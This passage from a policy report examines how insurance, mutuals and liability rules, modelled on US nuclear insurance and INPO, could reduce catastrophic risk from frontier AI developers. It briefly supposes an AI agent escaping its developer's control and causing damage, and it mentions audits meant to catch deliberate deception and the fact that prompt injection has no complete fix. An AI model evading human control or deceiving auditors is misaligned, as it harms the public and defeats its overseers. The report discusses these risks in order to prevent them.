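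Specialist insurers have a better record than general ones, and Trout says even critics of regulation by insurance agree. Most of the prominent successes involve mutuals, whose policyholders benefit directly when losses fall. Mutual ownership isn't essential, though, since Hartford Steam Boiler succeeded with outside shareholders.

When liability is clear, insurers have less scope to reduce claims by helping clients avoid blame. Under a negligence rule, a victim must show that the company was careless, and courts often judge this by what the rest of the industry does. This gives insurers a reason to bring the worst companies up to the industry's usual standard, but less reason to raise that standard. Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, which leaves less room to avoid claims through legal tactics.

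The law on AI is still far from clear. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's recent law on frontier AI focuses on reporting risks and safeguards rather than making developers liable for harm, and caps penalties at $1 million.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it was missing | Does it hold for AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
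| An inspector can recognise the hazard | Boilers, fuel tanks | Misconduct by company directors | Partly. Tests can measure common failures but miss rare ones, and the product keeps changing |
| Someone knows how to fix it | Boilers, fuel tanks | Much of cyber, where attackers adapt | Partly. Spending caps and narrow permissions work, but prompt injection has no complete fix |
| The policy is large enough to pay for close inspection | Factory boilers, nuclear plants | Small cyber policies, and fuel tanks, where cheap checks were enough | Mostly not. Many premiums would pay for only a shallow audit |
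| The insurer specialises in the risk | Boilers, nuclear plants | Many cyber insurers | Partly. AIUC and Armilla specialise, but other insurers provide much of the capital |
| Liability is clear and hard to avoid | Fuel tanks | Cyber, workplace discrimination | Not yet. Courts have decided few cases, and contracts often cap what a developer owes |

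## Covering catastrophic risks from frontier AI developers

A frontier developer could cause more harm than any insurer could pay for. If terrorists used a model to design a pathogen, for example, the losses might resemble those of COVID-19. Trout and colleagues put the pandemic's direct health costs at over $10 trillion in the United States alone. An insurer that covered even a small part of such a loss would have to work very differently from one that covered an AI agent that handles refunds.

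### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

No frontier model has caused a catastrophic loss, so insurers have no claims from which to estimate how often one will happen. They have to reason from causes, such as how a model might help an attacker and which safeguards would have to fail. Trout reviewed how insurers had priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and concluded that they price recognised dangers fairly well and unrecognised ones very badly. Before September 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold. Insurers know that AI might cause a catastrophe, but they could still overlook the way it happens.

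There are also very few developers to insure. Suppose five developers each have a $2 billion policy and a 0.1% chance a year of a catastrophe that uses it up. Their insurer would pay $10 million a year on average, but it would pay nothing in about 995 years out of 1,000, and a single claim would equal 200 years of average losses. An insurer with thousands of small policies can pay most of each year's claims out of that year's premiums, but the developers' insurer would need at least $2 billion available from the start, and its investors would want a return on that money.

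The five risks are probably also linked. Developers copy one another's methods, so a safeguard that fails at one company may fail at others. A catastrophe could also reduce the value of the insurer's investments just when it needed to sell them. Trout and colleagues note that the top AI-related companies have accounted for roughly three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT.

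Even if the insurer pays in full, the money may be too little or come too late to matter. A $2 billion payment covers 1% of a $200 billion loss. Workers exposed to asbestos in the 1950s sued decades later, and a company may no longer exist by the time such claims arrive. For the largest risks, insurance is therefore useful mainly if it makes the catastrophe less likely.

### How the United States insures nuclear reactors

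Nuclear power had most of these problems in the 1950s. Insurers did not offer the coverage that utilities wanted before building reactors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what an operator could owe after an accident, required operators to carry insurance, and promised government money for larger losses. Insurers then combined their capital in a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which ANI describes as a way to spread the risk from a small number of reactors across many companies. According to ANI's *Membership*, an insurer needs a financial strength rating of at least A− and a surplus of at least $100 million to join.

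The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sets out the current arrangement in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | ANI's members and their reinsurers | $500 million per site |
| Industry assessment | All reactor owners, after the accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion from 95 reactors |
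| Surcharge | The same owners, if a court finds that claims may exceed the first two layers | Up to about $7.9 million more per reactor, or $750 million |
| Further relief | Congress decides whether any is needed | No fixed amount |

The first three layers total just over $16 billion. Trout and colleagues say the government insures the last layer, but the NRC says only that Congress has committed to consider further relief. After a very large accident, victims' compensation beyond the first three layers would therefore depend on a political decision.

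The industry assessment gives every reactor owner a financial stake in the safety of other owners' reactors. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.58 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has engineers inspect the plants it insures. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* says they gather evidence for setting premiums, recommend ways to prevent accidents, and help investigate claims. Their findings determine an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. Trout reports that this factor correlates with the NRC's reports and with a private safety index, so the engineers seem able to tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

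The surcharge is probably too small to change much by itself. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site. If the rating can change that by 40%, a plant could save at most around $600,000 a year. An industry official quoted in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) said a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A plant manager would have a much stronger reason to avoid shutdowns than to improve the insurer's rating.

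Insurers may have judged the overall risk of reactor accidents better than the government did. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once per 400 years of operating a reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated once per 20,000 years. A later review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. This is encouraging for pricing AI catastrophes, but the study appeared two years after a major accident, which the premiums may already have reflected.

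### What changed after Three Mile Island

That accident was the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Insurers had been covering reactors for 22 years, and the plant had liability and property insurance.

The insurance worked well as compensation. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million by the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The property policy paid its full limit of $300 million, according to PropertyCasualty360's *New Dawn For Nuclear Insurers?* (2001). But neither insurance nor federal inspection had prevented the accident. A valve had stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. They hadn't been taught the lesson of a very similar incident at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier.

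The utilities formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a panel set up by President Carter recommended a new body (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). INPO inspects plants and circulates reports on incidents so other operators can learn from them. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive explains that when inspectors find a serious gap, they document the causes and work with the plant to fix it.

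INPO keeps its findings confidential, which encourages plants to be candid, and relies heavily on embarrassment among chief executives. Slides by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, list numerical grades, industry pressure and insurance rates among the ways it holds plants to account. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes a case in which a utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO then took them to the utility's board and to the NRC, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

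Insurance helps keep operators inside this system. Utilities began forming their own mutuals in 1973 to compete with commercial insurers, according to *The NTPL Insurance Market Today*. The main American one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), requires its members to belong to INPO. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site, to pay for making a damaged reactor safe and cleaning up. INPO membership is officially voluntary, but only NEIL sells this insurance, so an operator that left INPO could lose its cover and then break the NRC's rules.

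The NRC's licensing power makes this arrangement hard to escape. Without it, a utility that disliked INPO could leave NEIL and pay for its own losses, much as a rich AI developer can go without insurance today. The NRC can also order a dangerous plant to shut down, a serious threat that INPO can point to when a company resists. The NRC's own inspectors continue to visit plants regardless of what INPO or the insurers conclude.

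NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and credited it with today's high levels of safety. Camacho also cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns. The United States has had no comparable accident since 1979. It is hard to say how much of this is due to insurance, because the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident and plants earned more when they ran reliably. INPO also isn't an insurer, and the insurers probably contributed mainly by making membership difficult to refuse.

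AI developers would find it harder to cooperate this way. Most American utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so a utility in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Pennsylvania how to run a reactor. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. But they do share the risk that one company's disaster will turn the public and legislators against all of them.

### Two designs for compulsory AI insurance

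Trout argues that this kind of cover won't appear for frontier AI unless the law requires developers to buy it, and contrasts a poor design for that requirement with a better one.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | The few developers at the frontier |
| Losses covered | A wide range, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes, such as biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure |
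| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | Insurers can't exclude the named catastrophes |
| Who may sell | Almost anyone, including captives | Insurers rated A or better, with no captives that insure only their parent |

Under the broad design, Trout expects several specialist insurers to compete for a new market. They would put only modest effort into assessing each company, keep coverage limits low, and learn more from claims as they came in. That is a sensible way to learn about common failures, such as chatbots inventing refund policies, but it is useless for a catastrophe that may happen only once. Insurers would exclude the worst losses if the law let them, and the richest developers would use their own captive insurers. Trout concludes that the broad design would do little to reduce harm. It might still compensate more people for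 ordinary AI accidents, which is a reasonable aim.

The narrow design concentrates the risk in a few large policies. Because an insurer could have $2 billion at stake on one company, Trout expects it to study in advance how a catastrophe could happen and to press the developer to prevent it.

Insurers willing to sell these policies are hard to find. Trout reports that a few specialist insurers might cover a few hundred million dollars per developer at a yearly price of 6–10% of the limit, and that coverage much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. These figures come from conversations with insurers rather than from policies sold, so they only roughly indicate how reluctant insurers are. For comparison, nuclear operators pay about 0.3% of their limit. At 6–10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $120–200 million a year.

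To close the gap, Trout proposes that policymakers encourage developers to form a mutual, as the utilities did, and threaten to create a forced pool if they don't. In a forced pool, usually called a joint underwriting association, insurers jointly cover a risk they would otherwise turn down. Premiums would be higher than in a mutual, which returns its surpluses to its members, and Trout expects less investment in preventing losses. But a pool would not depend on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreeing to insure one another.

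### How much auditing the insurer would pay for

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $200 billion catastrophe, and its insurer would pay the first $2 billion. An audit leads to changes that halve that chance.

The expected loss to society falls from $200 million a year to $100 million, while the insurer's falls from $2 million to $1 million. An insurer that cared only about claims would therefore spend at most $1 million a year on work worth up to $100 million a year to society. That would barely pay for the moderate, AAL-2 audit described earlier, and would not pay for one designed to catch deliberate deception.

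The developer may have more at stake than its insurer. If it would lose $50 billion of assets in the catastrophe, halving the chance cuts its expected loss by $25 million a year. An insurer with a $2 billion limit adds little to that incentive if the developer judges the risk correctly, but adds more if the developer is too optimistic. Trout argues in the 2024 paper that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, since they will have moved fastest. A company's leaders can dismiss a disaster they don't expect more easily than a $120 million bill this year.

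But that premium may depend little on how safe the developer is. In the illustration, the insurer expects to pay only $2 million a year in claims, so nearly all of a $120 million premium covers the cost of capital and the insurer's uncertainty. Halving the risk would justify a discount of about $1 million, less than 1% of the premium. A discount that small would not persuade developers to improve safety, so the conditions of coverage would again matter more than the price.

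The illustration also leaves out smaller disasters, which are more likely. If the same developer has a 1% chance each year of a separate $2 billion accident, halving that chance gains the insurer another $10 million a year, so it would pay for a more expensive audit. But the audit would focus on the $2 billion accident, and would make the $200 billion one less likely only to the extent that the two had the same causes.

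A larger limit would bring the insurer's incentive closer to society's. If developers jointly covered $20 billion, halving the chance of a catastrophe would save them an average of $10 million a year in claims. But five developers would have to contribute $4 billion each, compared with $158 million per reactor in the nuclear system, and they would have to pay just after a catastrophe had frightened their investors. NEIL, a mutual insurer for nuclear plants, can demand up to ten times a member's yearly premium after a bad loss. AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, reports that NEIL requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral to back those payments. An AI mutual would need a similar rule, which could be expensive for a young company that depends on new investment.

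A mutual might spend more on prevention than its claims alone would justify, because its members also lose if a disaster discredits the industry. This is probably the best reason to prefer a mutual to a forced pool. The government could also set by law how thorough an audit the compulsory policy must include, whether or not the audit saves the insurer money. The insurer would then mainly arrange the audit and act on the results.

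### The government's share

Someone has to decide in advance what happens when losses exceed private coverage, however that coverage is structured. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI catastrophes but authorise it only once there is enough incident data to set sensible amounts. It prefers the Price-Anderson approach to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made companies less careful.

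According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues outline a scheme for AI in which private insurers would cover about the first $500 million of losses, an industry pool would add coverage in the low tens of billions of dollars, and the government would cover losses above that. The order matters because the people who can prevent a catastrophe would lose money before taxpayers do. If taxpayers paid from the first dollar, developers would have even less reason to be careful than they have now.

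The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe precisely, because a backstop with a vague trigger could leave victims waiting years for payment. CSIS points to the drug company Merck, which spent years arguing with its insurers over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya cyberattack. They settled in 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was to hear the case.

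A government that promises to pay can ask for something in return, such as stronger security or more disclosure. It can also help insurers judge the risk. Trout and colleagues suggest giving them summary scores that no private auditor could produce, drawn from classified tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

Capital markets could provide some of the money through catastrophe bonds. Investors in such a bond receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if the specified disaster happens. These bonds cover only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market. Some economists hope the bonds' prices would show how likely investors think an AI catastrophe is, but investors know far less about the risk than the developers do, and would need the same audits as an insurer.

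### Harm that nobody could compensate

No policy can pay for human extinction because no claimants or courts would remain, so an insurer would lose nothing extra by ignoring the possibility. Trout accepts this limit and proposes compulsory cover only for catastrophes that are still insurable. The hope is that precautions against those catastrophes would also reduce the risk of extinction. For example, better protection of a model's weights makes it harder for a thief to use the model for small or devastating attacks. But some precautions, such as research on whether a very capable model could escape human control, matter only for the worst cases, and an insurer has little financial reason to pay for them.

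Weil, who wants frontier developers to carry liability insurance, proposes filling this gap with punitive damages. Courts would award these on top of compensation when an accident could have been far worse. For example, an AI agent might escape its developer's control and do $10 million of damage before engineers stop it. If incidents like this have a 1% chance of becoming a $200 billion catastrophe, the expected loss is $2 billion, and a court could add that sum to the $10 million.

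In the earlier illustration, if such incidents had a 10% chance of happening each year, the developer's 0.1% chance of catastrophe would lead to an expected $200 million a year in punitive damages. Whoever had to pay those damages would save about $100 million a year by halving the risk, which equals the gain to society. Punitive damages would also work for extinction risk, at least in theory, because a court would award them before an extinction occurred.

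A court would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe. The award would be $2 billion if the court chose 1% and $20 million if it chose 0.01%, and experts disagree by at least that factor of 100. Some states, including California and New York, don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages, so in those states the incentive would fall on the developer, not its insurer. Trout and colleagues report that other scholars would limit or ban punitive damages for these catastrophes to make the liability easier to insure. Weil's approach seems better for prevention if courts can estimate the chance tolerably well, but it could make insurance even harder to find.

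It would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. A law that Illinois adopted in July 2026 may help because it requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. CSIS notes that a draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan also contains federal reporting rules. Neither measure would require developers to buy insurance. The most likely route to an insurance requirement in 2026 is Weil's suggested amendment to the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

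Trout would make developers' liability for catastrophes strict, limited and exclusive, as it is for nuclear accidents. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, the developer would owe no more than a fixed sum, and victims could claim only from the developer. Insurers could then concentrate their capital on one company instead of also covering its suppliers and customers for the same event. But a customer that switched off a safeguard might escape responsibility, unless the developer could recover the money from that customer.

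### Objections to relying on one private insurer

If private inspection works well, a government may decide it needs less of its own. Trout replies that the two often support each other, as when the threat of NRC action makes INPO's advice harder to ignore. Camacho reports, however, that the NRC plans to reduce its inspections, partly because it considers the nuclear industry's safety culture so strong. Yet of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Several others said they might join later, and most have yet to build a reactor. Still, a regulator that relies on a private inspector needs to make sure the riskiest newcomers can't avoid inspection by both.

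A single insurer may also prefer low standards. Courts usually judge carelessness by industry practice. Trout warns that an insurer covering every frontier developer might therefore oppose one client's safety improvement if it would make the others look careless. Strict liability would remove most of this incentive. But a monopoly insurer also gets the full benefit of its own safety research and can't lose clients to a laxer rival.

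The oil industry shows how badly a shared standard-setter can perform. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while also lobbying for oil companies. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, industry officials told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill that those standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The government had adopted many of them as regulations, so public rules became weak too. Ellis attributes INPO's success partly to its working only on nuclear safety. An AI mutual should likewise leave lobbying to other organisations, and have directors who don't work for its members.

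Compulsory cover could also protect the largest developers from competition. A premium of $120 million is a minor expense for Google but could stop a start-up from training its first frontier model. Trout would apply the requirement only to frontier developers. If the law were extended to smaller companies, Trout suggests that the required cover could increase with the scale of a company's activity. Trout argues that banning captives helps smaller developers, because the richest companies would otherwise insure themselves and leave the rest without an insurance market.

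The members of a mutual can still obstruct a newcomer. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, calls INPO a monopoly controlled by big utilities that don't want competitors, and says a plant's dues are about as large as its liability premium. The problem would be worse in AI, because the incumbents would be deciding whether a direct rival could legally operate. A forced pool run by outside insurers would be safer in this respect. If developers form a mutual instead, the law should require it to accept any company that meets its published standard, and should let a rejected applicant appeal to the regulator.
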